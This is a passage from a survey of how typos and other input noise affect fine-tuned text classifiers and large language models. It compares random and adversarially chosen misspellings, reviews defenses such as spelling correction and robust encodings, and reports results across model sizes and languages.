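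The difference probably arises because a paraphrase classifier has to match words across two texts. If only one question contains "Pyhton", its tokens no longer match "Python" in the other, and the model may treat the questions as being about different things. CheckList's published example has a typo in only one question, pairing "Why am I gettnig lazy?" with "Why are we so lazy?"

None of these experiments shows that a typo in one text is worse than typos in both. In one example, Moradi and Samwald put "witner" in the first sentence and "brnach" in the second. RoBERTa scored the sentences' similarity at 3.5, compared with a human score of 4.2. Two different typos can disrupt two matches, so they may well be worse than one. Only the same misspelling in both texts would preserve the match. Testing this would require comparing the same pairs with a typo in only the first text, a typo in only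 the second, different typos in both, and the same typo in both.

Some evidence also suggests that pairs aren't always more fragile. Look-alike letters lowered BERT's score by 23 points on Quora pairs, where Dhole and colleagues changed only the first question, but lowered RoBERTa's by 38 points on SST-2. This comparison is inconclusive because the models differ, but the ranking of tasks evidently depends on the type of noise. If the matching explanation is right, typos should mainly make classifiers miss real duplicates. Whether they do is unclear, because the published failure rates don't separate duplicates from other pairs.

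### Larger fine-tuned models

Later fine-tuned models handled misspellings much better, at least in a related task. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues fine-tuned 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters for *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023), and ran their spelling tests on the inference dataset MNLI. The best accuracy on each of the eight spelling tests was between 89.5% and 90.6%, compared with a little over 91% on ordinary text, so spelling errors lowered the best models' accuracy by only one or two points.

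Swapping letters in content words, such as nouns and verbs, left the best accuracy at about 89.6%, compared with about 90.5% for function words, such as "the" and "of". This difference is small, but Sun and colleagues found a much larger one in the same direction.

Gupta and colleagues ran an updated set of 53 CheckList tests for Quora question pairs on 19 models. All the models scored above 89% on the standard test data, but even the best reached 95% accuracy on fewer than half of the CheckList tests. Larger models generally did better, though not on every test. Only one of the 53 tests adds typos, so most of the failures involve other skills, such as telling "before" from "after" or recognizing that changing a name makes two questions different.

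## Random noise compared with noise chosen by an adversary, and the remedies for each

Random typos usually lower a fine-tuned classifier's accuracy by a few points. If somebody tries many typos on the same text and keeps the most harmful one, the same classifier can do worse than guessing. Some remedies help against both kinds of noise, while others help only against random noise.

### Average-case and worst-case accuracy

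Let *x* be the clean text, *y* its correct label, *f* the model and *A(x)* the set of altered versions that the test allows, such as those with one typo anywhere in the text.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Average-case accuracy | Average over texts of: average over x′ in A(x) of 1[f(x′) = y] | The average share of versions that the model gets right |
| Worst-case accuracy | Average over texts of: minimum over x′ in A(x) of 1[f(x′) = y] | The share of texts for which the model gets every version right |

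The expression 1[f(x′) = y] equals 1 if the model answers the altered text x′ correctly and 0 otherwise, so one wrong answer on any altered version of a text makes the minimum for that text 0. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) uses the second formula to define robustness to spelling errors.

Suppose a classifier gets every clean text right, the test allows 200 edits per text, and each edit has an independent 1% chance of flipping the prediction. A random edit then costs one point of accuracy. The chance that at least one of the 200 edits flips the prediction is

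1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

so worst-case accuracy is only 13%.

As with consistency scores, it is unrealistic to assume that each edit is independently likely to cause an error, because a model may classify an enthusiastic review correctly despite any typo but misclassify a lukewarm one after any of dozens of typos. The table shows how much this clustering of errors matters when 1% of all edits cause an error.

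| How the failures are spread | Average-case accuracy | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of texts fail on all 200 edits, the rest on none | 99% | 99% |
| Each edit fails independently | 99% | 13% |
| Every text fails on exactly 2 of its 200 edits | 99% | 0% |

Average-case accuracy therefore reveals very little about worst-case accuracy, except that the worst case cannot be better.

Real classifiers fall between these extremes. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, took 1,000 sentences from SST-2 and made at least 100 random noisy versions of each at every noise level. They report both measures for the smaller version of RoBERTa.

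| Random typos | Average accuracy | Sentences with every version right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| One typo in each of 5% of words | 94.2% | 64.2% |
| One typo in each of 20% of words | 91.3% | 39.8% |
| 5% of characters | 90.1% | 35.5% |
| 10% of characters | 84.5% | 13.5% |

The lightest level, about one typo per sentence, lowered accuracy by 1.1 points on average, but nearly a third of the sentences that RoBERTa had classified correctly failed in at least one version. If failures were independent, at an accuracy of 90.1% only about 0.003% of sentences would be classified correctly in all 100 tries. The actual figure was 35.5%, so some sentences are much more fragile than others.

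### One edit chosen by trial and error

Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on the two-label Stanford Sentiment Treebank, where it reached 90.3% accuracy. Their program could swap, drop or add inner letters, or replace them with keyboard neighbours, but it skipped very common words such as "the" and words of fewer than four letters. For each sentence, it tried every allowed edit until one changed the prediction. For a second edit, it kept the single edit that had lowered the model's confidence most and searched the remaining words.

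| Allowed edits | Accuracy after one chosen edit | Accuracy after two |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | 64.1% | 47.4% |
| Drop | 59.2% | 39.9% |
| Neighbouring key | 54.3% | 34.9% |
| Add | 46.2% | 26.4% |
| Any of the four | 45.8% | 24.6% |

One chosen edit was enough to lower BERT's accuracy to slightly below that of a coin toss. In one example, BERT correctly classified a review that called a film "beautiful", but switched to "negative" when the word was misspelled as "beuatiful". Few of these errors occurred because the edit changed the review's sentiment. When people checked 50 of the altered reviews that BERT had misclassified, 48 still matched their original sentiment labels, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered reviews.

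The results for paraphrase detection are similar. On 200 pairs from MRPC, BERT's accuracy fell from 89.0% to 60.0% after one adversarial edit and to 31.0% after two, less than half the accuracy of always answering "paraphrase".

The paper does not test the same classifiers on random edits, so the best comparison comes from Sun and colleagues' results for BERT on the same treebank. The most informative word is the one with the highest gradient.

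| How the typo was chosen | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with one typo | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the least informative word | 92.9% | 91.7% | 1.2 points |
| In a random word | 92.9% | 86.1% | 6.8 points |
| In the most informative word | 92.9% | 69.0% | 23.9 points |
| By trying every allowed edit (Pruthi and colleagues) | 90.3% | 45.8% | 44.5 points |

Accuracy falls further when more effort goes into choosing the noise. Sun and colleagues report a loss of 22.6 points when the most informative word is altered, which matches a second experiment in which accuracy fell to 70.3%.

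The second experiment tested two older classifiers on the sentences with typos chosen against BERT. They lost only about 6 points each, falling from 85.4% to 79.0% and from 85.7% to 79.8%. Most of the harm was therefore specific to BERT.

Aiming typos at important words finds failures quickly but misses many. In Sun's test, accuracy stopped falling at 53.0% after seven aimed typos, because the program kept returning to words it had already misspelt. Random typos had no such limit and eventually did more damage. A test by Chen and colleagues, with 5% of characters changed, showed the same pattern. Aimed typos lowered RoBERTa's average accuracy to 71.7%, compared with 90.1% for random ones. But 66.3% of sentences survived every aimed version, while only 35.5% survived all of the more than one hundred random versions. Chen and colleagues suggest that the aimed search covers too few words.

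### Why smaller units gave an attacker more options

Pruthi and colleagues found that adversarially chosen edits did more harm to models that read characters or subwords than to models that read only whole words. This happened even though character and subword models keep most of a misspelt word.

| What the model reads | Clean accuracy | One chosen edit | Two chosen edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words | 79.2% | 58.6% | 40.2% |
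| Words and characters | 80.5% | 56.6% | 35.6% |
| Characters | 70.3% | 32.6% | 14.0% |
| Subwords (BERT) | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |

The first three models are the same kind of network, so the comparison between them is fairly clean. BERT differs in many other ways.

The difference comes from how many distinct inputs the attacker can give the model. There are about 200 ways to add one letter inside "beautiful". A word-level model replaces all the results with the same placeholder, so the attacker has only one option for that word. A character or subword model receives a different input each time, which gives the attacker about 200 chances to find one that causes an error. The number of options also helps explain why added letters did the most harm, since "beautiful" allows only seven deletions and six swaps of inner letters.

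Pruthi and colleagues call this property sensitivity and measure it as

sensitivity = (different inputs that reach the classifier) ÷ (edits tried)

averaged over sentences. A low value means that most edits look the same to the classifier.

This result is compatible with evidence that byte-level models handle random noise better than subword models. A random typo is only one attempt at causing an error, and a model that still receives most of the letters will usually handle it correctly. Having more possible changes to the text helps only an adversary who can compare their effects and choose among them.

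### What each kind of test can show

An average-case test estimates how many errors a model will make in use, provided the simulated noise resembles the users' noise. It cannot rule out that some small edit breaks the model. A worst-case test can find such an edit but does not measure how often anyone will make it.

Most worst-case tests don't find the true worst case. Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) point out in *Robust Encodings* that accuracy against a search program is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, because the search can miss versions of the text that the model gets wrong. If every word may contain one typo, "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 versions and an average SST-2 review has about 10⁹⁷. Testing every version is practical only when very few edits are allowed, as in the one-edit test on BERT.

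An adversarial search also exposes mistakes in the test itself. Suppose one of 200 possible edits turns "treat" into "threat" and changes the sentiment. Random sampling will pick that edit about once in 200 draws, but a full search will find it every time and count the model's correct answer as a failure. Chen and colleagues therefore had three people judge 50 successful typo attacks at each noise level. The judges accepted 96% with 5% of characters changed and 94% with 10%, but only 26% with 30% and 6% with 50%. Worst-case scores at the two higher noise levels therefore reflect unreadable text more than the model's reliability.

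Mathematics gives a reason to expect a large gap between the two kinds of noise. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) shows that classifiers whose inputs are long lists of numbers can withstand random noise even on inputs very close to the decision boundary, where the predicted label changes. This is because a random push goes mostly in directions that don't lead to the boundary. In a space with *d* dimensions, only about 1/√*d* of its length points in any particular direction, so with 10,000 dimensions a random push has to be about 100 times as long as a direct one to reach a flat boundary. The ratio doesn't carry over to text, because typos are jumps between separate strings rather than small pushes, but in text, too, few of the possible edits lead towards a wrong answer.

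The argument against worst-case tests is that ordinary writers don't try 200 versions of a film review and post the one that confuses a classifier. In the example with independent failures, a company that receives 10,000 messages with one random edit each should expect about 100 extra errors, while an estimate based on the worst-case figure would be 8,700.

A service with many users will encounter rare failures even without an adversary. A million such messages would produce about 10,000 errors, some of which may come from common typos that recur every day. Average-case accuracy already includes these errors if the test uses realistic typos. Scale therefore makes the worst case important mainly when a single error does serious damage, because a failure that occurs once in a million messages will eventually happen.

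Repeated random tries amount to a search. Suppose 1% of edits to a particular complaint make a support system mark it as urgent. A customer who resends the complaint with different random typos has about a 10% chance of success within 10 tries and a 63% chance within 100. The customer needs to know only the result of each try, not how the model works. The RoBERTa experiment showed the same effect when 5% of characters were changed. One random version lowered the score by about 5 points, while trying a hundred or more lowered it by about 60.

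The right measure therefore depends on the people who write the texts. If they never see the model's answer, as with comments in a customer survey, it is average-case accuracy. If they can see the answer, have a reason to want a different one and can try again, worst-case accuracy is closer to what will happen.

### Remedies under both kinds of noise

The table combines two experiments with BERT. In *CharBERT*, Ma, Cui and colleagues (2020) put random typos in about half the words of QNLI, a test of judging whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. They call the typos attacks but chose them without using the model. Jones and colleagues allowed one typo in every word of sentiment and paraphrase data and used a search program to find combinations that caused errors. Each cell shows accuracy on clean text, then on noisy text.

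| Remedy | Random typos, QNLI | Chosen typos, SST-2 | Chosen typos, MRPC | Chosen typos, QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.7 / 63.4 | 93.8 / 8.7 | 87.7 / 10.0 | 91.3 / 17.4 |
| Training on noisy text | 90.8 / 75.8 | 92.2 / 17.1 | 84.3 / 1.0 | 88.7 / 27.6 |
| Word recognition | 84.0 / 76.1 | 89.6 / 53.2 | 80.9 / 30.1 | 87.6 / 52.0 |
| Character-aware model | 91.7 / 80.1 | – | – | – |
| Robust encodings | – | 83.1 / 82.1 | 83.8 / 82.8 | 85.0 / 83.2 |

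The columns differ in task and noise level, so they give only an approximate comparison of random and chosen typos. The ranking of the remedies within each column is more informative. Training on noisy text worked nearly as well as word recognition against random typos, but far worse than it against chosen ones.

### Training on noisy text

The simplest remedy is to add typos to the training texts and keep their labels. In one experiment, random typos lowered BERT's score on QNLI by 27.3 points, and showing the model such typos during extra pretraining recovered 12.4 of those points with no loss on clean text. When Jones and colleagues instead added four noisy copies of each example during fine-tuning, accuracy on clean text fell by 1.6 to 3.4 points on the sentiment and paraphrase datasets.

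Training text should contain about as much noise as users' own writing. Náplava and colleagues trained a Czech grammatical analysis tool on text with different amounts of error and tested it on the typical errors of four groups of writers. For every group, the tool did best when its training text had about as many errors as that group's writing.

Training on noisy text barely helps against typos chosen by an adversary, and it can lower accuracy. In Pruthi and colleagues' one-edit test, BERT's accuracy was 45.8% without a remedy and 41.0% after training on random typos. Adversarial training, which repeatedly finds edits that fool the current model and adds them to the training data, raised accuracy only to 47.0%. Both models trained on typos had learned their training examples well but failed when the typos fell in new words.

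Training on a random sample of typos can teach a model what typical errors look like, but an attacker needs only one error that the sample missed. Sperduti and Moreo note that covering every letter combination a misspelling can produce is nearly impossible. They add that artificial noise tends to overrepresent some kinds of error, and that people's spelling habits change after training ends.

### Spelling correction and word recognition

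Another approach is to repair the text before it reaches the classifier. One repair program can then serve many classifiers without retraining any of them.

Náplava and colleagues compared correcting the text first with noisy training, at realistic error rates. Correction worked better for grammatical analysis and for finding names, where training data was limited. Noisy training worked better for translation, where data was plentiful. On their real Czech sentences, correction raised the translation score by only 0.8 BLEU, compared with 3.7 for noisy training, and it lowered the score on hand-corrected sentences by 0.5. Both remedies did worse than the ordinary model on clean text but overtook it by the time about 5% of the words and punctuation marks contained errors. The researchers didn't test either remedy on sentiment or paraphrase classification.

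Pruthi and colleagues designed a word recognizer to handle typos chosen by an adversary. For each word, it receives the first letter, the last letter and the letters in between without their order, and it uses the rest of the sentence to predict the intended word. It knows 10,000 words. They tried three ways of handling a word it doesn't recognize: leaving it unchanged, passing it to a second recognizer with a larger vocabulary, or replacing it with the neutral word "a". They also tested After the Deadline, an open-source spell checker, for comparison.

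| Repair method | Words still wrong | Sentiment, clean | Sentiment, one chosen edit | MRPC, clean | MRPC, one chosen edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.3% | 45.8% | 89.0% | 60.0% |
| Spell checker | 11.2% | 89.0% | 67.0% | 89.9% | 75.8% |
| Recognizer, unknown words unchanged | 10.2% | 89.8% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 84.5% |
| Recognizer with a second recognizer | 6.9% | 89.3% | 73.0% | – | – |
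| Recognizer, unknown words become "a" | 10.6% | 88.3% | 75.0% | 84.0% | 82.5% |

Using a second recognizer for unknown words was the most accurate repair method, but replacing them with "a" was a better defence because it gave the attacker fewer options. With "a" as the replacement, 100 edits to a word produced about 11 distinct inputs to BERT, compared with 15 for the second recognizer and 30 when unknown words were left unchanged. Swapped letters had no effect on sentiment accuracy, because the recognizer ignores the order of inner letters.

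Replacing unknown words with "a" lowered scores by 2 points on clean sentiment data and by 5 on MRPC, a paraphrase dataset, where it removed correctly spelt names. Removing a name from a film review usually doesn't change its sentiment, but two news sentences about different people may look like paraphrases without the names.

A defence can also look stronger than it is if the test allows few edits. This recognizer kept sentiment accuracy at 75.0% when the attacker could make one edit. When Jones and colleagues allowed a typo in every word, a recognizer of the same design had an accuracy of only 53.2%. They tried only a small fraction of the possible versions, so worst-case accuracy is probably lower.

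Repair can also change text that contains no error. Sperduti and Moreo give the example of regional spellings such as "labor" and "labour", both of which a classifier should accept.

### Robust encodings

Jones and colleagues' own remedy doesn't try to recover the intended word. It gives words that typos could confuse the same code, so that the classifier cannot react to the difference. The steps are:

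1. Take the 100,000 most frequent words.
2. Link two words if a single typo could turn both into the same string. "At" and "aunt", for example, can both become "aut".
3. Put linked words into groups, and replace each word with the most frequent member of its group.
4. Treat a misspelling as the most frequent word it could have come from. If there is no such word, replace it with a blank.
5. Fine-tune BERT on the encoded text.

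The difficulty is deciding how large the groups should be. If all linked words share a group, hardly any typo can change the code, but "at" and "about" end up together through a chain of links although no typo connects them directly. If every word has its own group, the classifier keeps all the detail and has no protection. Jones and colleagues start with separate words and merge groups as long as this improves a weighted sum:

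score = 0.3 × fidelity + 0.7 × stability

Fidelity is high when frequent words keep separate codes. Stability is high when the typos of a word lead to few different codes.

For 66% of SST-2 sentences, every allowed combination of typos produced the same encoded text. Most others had so few encoded versions that the researchers could run the classifier on each one. They therefore calculated the true worst-case accuracy, which was 80.7% on SST-2, 80.9% on MRPC and 81.4% on QQP. No attack limited to the allowed edits can lower these figures.

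Robust encodings lowered scores on clean text by 10.7 points on SST-2, 3.9 on MRPC and 6.3 on QQP, which makes them a poor choice for ordinary noise. BERT loses at most about seven points to one random typo per sentence. That would still leave it at about 87% on SST-2, above the 83.1% that the encoded model reaches on clean text.

Protecting against a narrower kind of noise lowers accuracy on clean text much less. If the attacker can only scramble inner letters, grouping words that share a first letter, a last letter and the same letters in between is enough. Sperduti and Moreo describe a similar method that sorts the inner letters alphabetically, turning "embedding" and all its scrambled forms into "ebddeimng". With such groups, Jones and colleagues reached 93.2% on SST-2 for both clean and scrambled text, 0.6 points below ordinary BERT on clean text. The search program had reduced ordinary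 BERT to 28.1%. Accuracy on clean text did not fall on MRPC, but fell by 4.3 points on QQP.

### Text normalisation

Normalisation uses fixed rules to convert unusual characters into ordinary ones. *Adversarial Text Normalization* (Bitton, Pavlova and Evtimov, 2022) describes a program that removes invisible characters and stray punctuation inside words and replaces decorative letters with plain ones. It needs no training and processed about 77 texts per second on one server processor. On a difficult inference dataset, it raised accuracy on text with invisible characters by up to 29 points.

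If a rule restores the original text exactly, it works equally well against random and chosen noise, because the classifier receives the same input either way. However, the program does not correct ordinary typos, joined words or simple leetspeak such as "tex7". Bitton and colleagues kept the rules simple because rules that require knowledge of words would have made the program too slow. They recommend combining normalisation with retraining, which can handle changes that simple rules cannot reverse.

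The rules usually do little harm to clean text, but they can damage text in which an unusual character has a purpose. For instance, removing punctuation inside words could break a web address, so the program skips anything that looks like one.

### Character- and byte-level models

CharBERT, the character-aware model in the comparison above, extends BERT with a second channel that processes individual letters. After each layer, the model combines the two channels and then separates them again. Pretraining trains the letter channel to restore words with dropped, added or swapped letters. CharBERT adds 5 million parameters to BERT's 110 million.

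CharBERT was the only remedy in the comparison that clearly improved accuracy on clean text. It gained 1.0 point on QNLI and also scored higher than BERT on clean MRPC (87.8% against 86.7%) and QQP (91.0% against 90.6%). Ma and colleagues didn't test it on noisy versions of MRPC or QQP.

On noisy QNLI, CharBERT benefited more from pretraining to restore misspelt words than from its letter channel. With the letter channel but without that pretraining, it scored 68.3%, about 5 points more than BERT. BERT with the pretraining but no letter channel scored 75.8%, and the full model, which combines both, scored 80.1%.

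Altıntaş and colleagues' 2025 comparison found a byte-level model more robust, but tested it only on fixed changes to the input, without searching for changes that would make it fail. A model that distinguishes every spelling may still give an attacker more changes to try. Sperduti and Moreo also describe PIXEL, a language model that processes text as an image. It handles characters that look alike, such as "0" and "O", well, but a missing letter also changes the image.

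### When a remedy is worth its cost

For ordinary noise, a remedy improves overall accuracy if

(share of noisy texts) × (gain on noisy text) > (share of clean texts) × (loss on clean text)

In the QNLI experiment, word recognition raised the score by 12.7 points on noisy text and lowered it by 6.7 on clean text. It would therefore improve the overall score only if more than about 35% of the texts were as noisy as the test data, which had errors in half the words. Few services receive text that noisy. Noisy pretraining raised the score on noisy text almost as much without lowering it on clean text, so it would help at any noise level.

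This calculation doesn't apply to an attacker, who will make every text noisy if that works. Losing 10 points on clean text may then be acceptable, because the alternative could be a classifier that fails on most tampered texts.

All these remedies were developed for models from 2018 and 2019, which had more room to improve. The best fine-tuned models in Gupta and colleagues' 2023 tests lost only one or two points to spelling errors, so a spell checker that lowers clean accuracy by one point could easily do more harm than good. Zhou and colleagues' 2026 method, which subtracts the average shift that noise causes inside an LLM, suits such models better because it doesn't alter the text or retrain the whole network. But it relies on random perturbations pushing the model's internal values in a common direction, and an attacker who can choose among hundreds of edits may find one that pushes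 them in a different direction.

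## Large language models under ordinary noise

LLMs are so accurate on film reviews that noise can lower their scores only slightly. Their scores fall more on factual questions, on mathematics and in several languages other than English. Researchers disagree about whether these losses will disappear as models get better at each task.

### Film reviews

In February 2026, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues published tests of nine open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 4 Maverick. The models classified 95 to 97% of IMDB reviews correctly. Depending on the model, the answer stayed the same across all 24 versions for 81 to 94% of reviews.

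The model's answers were mostly right even on the unstable reviews, so a consistency of 81% is compatible with an accuracy of 95%. With 24 versions of each of 100 reviews, a model gives 2,400 answers, and at 95% accuracy 120 of them are wrong. If 19 reviews are unstable, they average at most about six wrong answers out of 24.

The sample had only 100 texts from each dataset. The 95% confidence interval for a consistency of 81% is roughly 72% to 88%, so small differences between the models are weak evidence that one is more consistent than another.

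The test also provides little evidence about spelling, since its 24 versions mostly vary the prompt and settings, and their only noise is replaced spaces or a random string at each end. The published analysis of variance allows a rough estimate of the effect of noise alone. By that estimate, accuracy differed across the three noise conditions, one of which was clean text, by about 0.4 points on IMDB, about 2 points on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, and 3 to 4 points on the exam questions of MMLU.

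IMDB reviews are also long and full of opinions, and adding random characters at either end leaves those opinions intact. The result may not carry over to single sentences with a typo in the word that expresses the opinion. The 2024 stability test of ChatGPT's sentiment analysis came closer to that case by misspelling one word per review, but it is now mainly of historical interest because OpenAI has since released several generations of models.

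### Abusive statements and pairs of sentences

Ackerman and colleagues used noise that people produce when typing: typos, changed capitals, missing punctuation and extra spaces. In one task, which resembles sentiment classification, the model reads a short statement and decides whether it abuses people because of their religion, race or gender. Llama 3 70B, a strong open model in 2024, scored 80% on the clean statements and 79% on about six noisy versions of each.

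More answers changed than the one-point drop suggests. The absolute Cohen's h, which counts changes in both directions, was 0.06. With six versions per statement, that corresponds to roughly 4 to 7% of answers changing. Answers that became correct offset most of those that became wrong. On BoolQ, the same noise lowered the model's accuracy from 89% to 88%.

The nearest comparison for pairs of texts is the multilingual inference dataset XNLI, which has three possible labels. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* reports results for 18 models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2 families, with typos from the MulTypo generator in 10, 40 or 70% of the words. The typos were only in the texts, not in the instructions.

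With 10% of words misspelt, the Qwen models' inference scores hardly changed. Even at 70%, the OLMo models lost fewer than 10 points. Mathematics scores fell further, so MulTypo's developers conclude that classification is more robust than reasoning.

That conclusion depends partly on how much each score could fall. A model that guesses gets about 33% on inference but close to 0% on mathematics, where it has to produce a number. The table shows how much of its score above guessing level the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model lost between 10% and 70% noise, based on its results in English, German, French and Hindi.

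| Task | Score from guessing | 10% of words misspelt | 70% of words misspelt | Loss of the part above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 33% | 55.8 | 43.2 | 56% |
| Exam questions | 25% | 43.4 | 31.3 | 66% |
| Reading comprehension | 25% | 76.6 | 61.9 | 29% |
| School mathematics | About 0% | 53.8 | 38.8 | 28% |

By this measure, inference was one of the most fragile tasks at high noise levels. MulTypo never changes numbers, which protects mathematics, so the table doesn't prove that mathematics is more robust. It shows that a small drop in points can hide a large loss of ability if the model didn't start far above guessing. A paraphrase test with two labels has the same problem, because guessing gets about half the answers right.

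### Factual questions and mathematics

Superficial noise hurt Llama 3 70B more on factual questions than on abusive statements. On PopQA, which asks about subjects such as people, books and countries, its accuracy fell from 37% to 32%. The absolute Cohen's h of 0.12 suggests that between 7 and 14% of answers switched between right and wrong. A likely reason for the larger drop is that a short factual question depends on one name, and if a typo hides that name, the rest of the question contains few clues to the answer.

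Ackerman and colleagues write that rewording a question lowers scores more than superficial noise does on all three datasets. Their figures don't support this for PopQA, where the model scored 34% on paraphrases, two points higher than on noisy questions.

Ayadi and colleagues (July 2026) tested Llama models on 1,000 quiz questions from TriviaQA. They used 15 kinds of noise, from swapped letters and leetspeak to slang, emojis and words in another language, and made 4 or 16 changes per prompt. The table gives the uncompressed models' average accuracy over all 15 kinds.

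| Model | No changes | 4 changes | 16 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.8% | 19.2% | 7.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.9% | 38.4% | 18.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.1% | 51.9% | 28.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 72.8% | 70.6% | 50.3% |

Four changes in a short quiz question are more than most people would leave in, and 16 can make the question hard to read, so the results in the last column are weak evidence about ordinary use.

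The averages also combine very different kinds of noise. For the 8B model, the standard deviation between kinds was 7 points with 4 changes and 16 points with 16 changes. The paper breaks the results down by kind, including leetspeak and changes of case, but only in a chart without numbers, so leetspeak and typos can't be ranked precisely from this test.

They also tested whether the models' uncertainty predicted errors, measuring it as entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. The score is the chance that a wrong answer has higher entropy than a right one, so 50% is no better than chance. Noise made the 8B model wrong more often and made its entropy slightly less useful for identifying wrong answers. The score fell from 71.5% on clean questions to 69.1% with 4 changes and 64.0% with 16.

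The 70B model, by contrast, scored 50.3% on clean questions, no better than chance, and 59.5% on questions with 16 changes. A company that had a person check this model's uncertain answers would therefore have gained almost nothing on clean text, even though the model was the most accurate of the four.

In mathematics, misreading the question can spoil every later step. The instruction-tuned Gemma models' average score on school-level word problems fell from about 48% to 33% when 40% of words were misspelt. The MulTypo study also tested three Qwen 3 models in five languages on much harder problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Accuracy fell for nearly every model and language as typos increased. With only 60 problems per language, each problem is worth 1.7 percentage points, so small differences could be due to chance.

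### Results by language

Typos did more harm in some languages than in others, but the pattern does not fully fit the usual explanation that models are robust in languages with plenty of training data. The table shows the share of its clean score that each model family lost when 10% of words contained a MulTypo typo, averaged over tasks.

| Language | Gemma 3 | Qwen 3 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
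| English | Gained 2.0% | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| Greek | Gained 0.2% | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| German | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| French | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| Arabic | 9.7% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
| Hindi | 9.4% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| Russian | 11.9% | 4.7% | 15.8% |
| Bengali | 10.6% | 17.5% | 5.9% |

MulTypo's developers conclude that models are more robust in languages with a Latin script and a lot of training data, and most robust in English. Gemma and OLMo were most robust in English, but Qwen's performance fell more in English than in German, French, Russian or Arabic. Greek is another exception, because performance fell little despite its non-Latin script. Russian has plenty of training data, but in two of the three model families performance fell more in Russian than in any other language.

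Some of these differences may come from the tasks, because not every dataset exists in every language. A language with many mathematics questions in its average will look more fragile than one without any. Translation gives a cleaner comparison. Gemma models coped better with typos when translating from English than into it. The typos were in the source text, so the models seem better at repairing English than other languages.

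Mibayashi and Ohshima put five kinds of input errors into 384 Japanese multiple-choice questions and tested 11 models with 0.5 to 20 billion parameters. They altered about 10% of the eligible characters or words in each question, with a minimum of one.

| Error | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60.9% |
| Two keys in the wrong order | 56.2% |
| One wrong key | 54.2% |
| Wrong word with the same sound | 60.5% |
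| English word typed in Japanese mode | 60.9% |
| Wide letters and digits | 61.0% |

The two keyboard slips did nearly all the damage, probably because converting mistyped letters into Japanese characters can produce a meaningless string.

Replacing a word with one that sounds the same did surprisingly little harm. In one question, "currently" became "original sin", and the model still identified the right game controller, evidently because the rest of the question mentioned Nintendo and the year 2024. An automatic check would probably reject such a substitution because it changes the sentence's literal meaning, but a reader could easily guess what the writer meant.

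### Larger, tuned and compressed models

Larger models usually lose less of their score to misspellings. With 10% of words misspelt, the smallest Gemma model lost 9.9% of its average score, the medium one 5.7% and the largest, with 12 billion parameters, 3.7%. Losses in the OLMo family also shrank with model size, from 9.5% to 4.3%. In the Qwen family, however, the smallest and largest models both lost 5.7%, and the medium one lost 8.2%.

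Instruction tuning made models more accurate on clean text without making them more robust. Tuned models often lost at least as many points on noisy text as untuned ones. Adding up to three solved examples to the prompt made Gemma and Qwen more accurate, but the gap between clean and noisy text stayed about the same. The MulTypo paper suggests that instruction tuning relies too heavily on clean prompts. Another reason may be that a model with a higher clean score has more points to lose.

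Many companies compress LLMs to run them on cheaper hardware. Quantization does this by storing each parameter with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. Ayadi and colleagues compared Llama 3 8B with five 4-bit versions of it and found that the compressed models stayed close to the original's accuracy under all 15 kinds of noise, even though rounding the parameters could make a model more sensitive to small changes in its input.

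They go further and state that quantization makes LLMs more robust. Their evidence is mostly that some compressed models estimated uncertainty better on noisy questions than the original did. They also found that 4-bit models were the most accurate on noisy text among models using the same amount of memory. With the same memory, a 4-bit model has four times as many parameters as a 16-bit one, so much of its advantage comes from being a larger model. The experiments support the more modest claim that 4-bit compression does little harm under noise. Compression to 2 bits did considerable harm, with or without noise.

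### GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5

The tests above used open models, most of them small. In an October 2026 version of their paper, Romanou and colleagues also tested two commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Both companies have since released stronger models.

The table shows results on six multiple-choice tests, including MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each figure is the largest loss within a group of changes, averaged over the tests. The first group contains typos, extra spaces, joined and split words, and deleted function words. The second contains spaces, quotation marks or newlines added before and after the prompt.

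| Model | Largest loss from changes to words | Largest loss from added characters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 points | 1.9 points |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 points | 0.8 points |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 points | 5.4 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 points | 6.7 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 points | 21.6 points |

Characters added around the prompt barely affected the commercial models but badly hurt the small Llama model's performance. When the words themselves were changed, GPT-5 lost about as many points as a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Romanou and colleagues conclude that making models larger has not solved the problem.

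An ordinary user would see smaller losses than these, for two reasons. The typo generator had a 50% chance of altering each word, and the joining and splitting rules altered 30% of words, whereas people on phones leave an error in roughly one word in seven. The researchers also ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which saves money but prevents the model from working through a garbled question, and they expect it to do better with more reasoning.

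Typos alone had a much milder effect. Claude Opus 4.5 lost about 2% on MMLU when about half the words contained an error, which suggests that a few typos in a message would rarely change this model's answer.

Chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, made Claude Opus 4.5 more accurate but only slightly more robust. Typos, deleted function words and extra spaces lowered its accuracy by an average of 2.8 points without chain-of-thought and 2.4 points with it. An LLM judge also rated the written reasoning as worse on noisy questions, so the model evidently doesn't begin by correcting the text.

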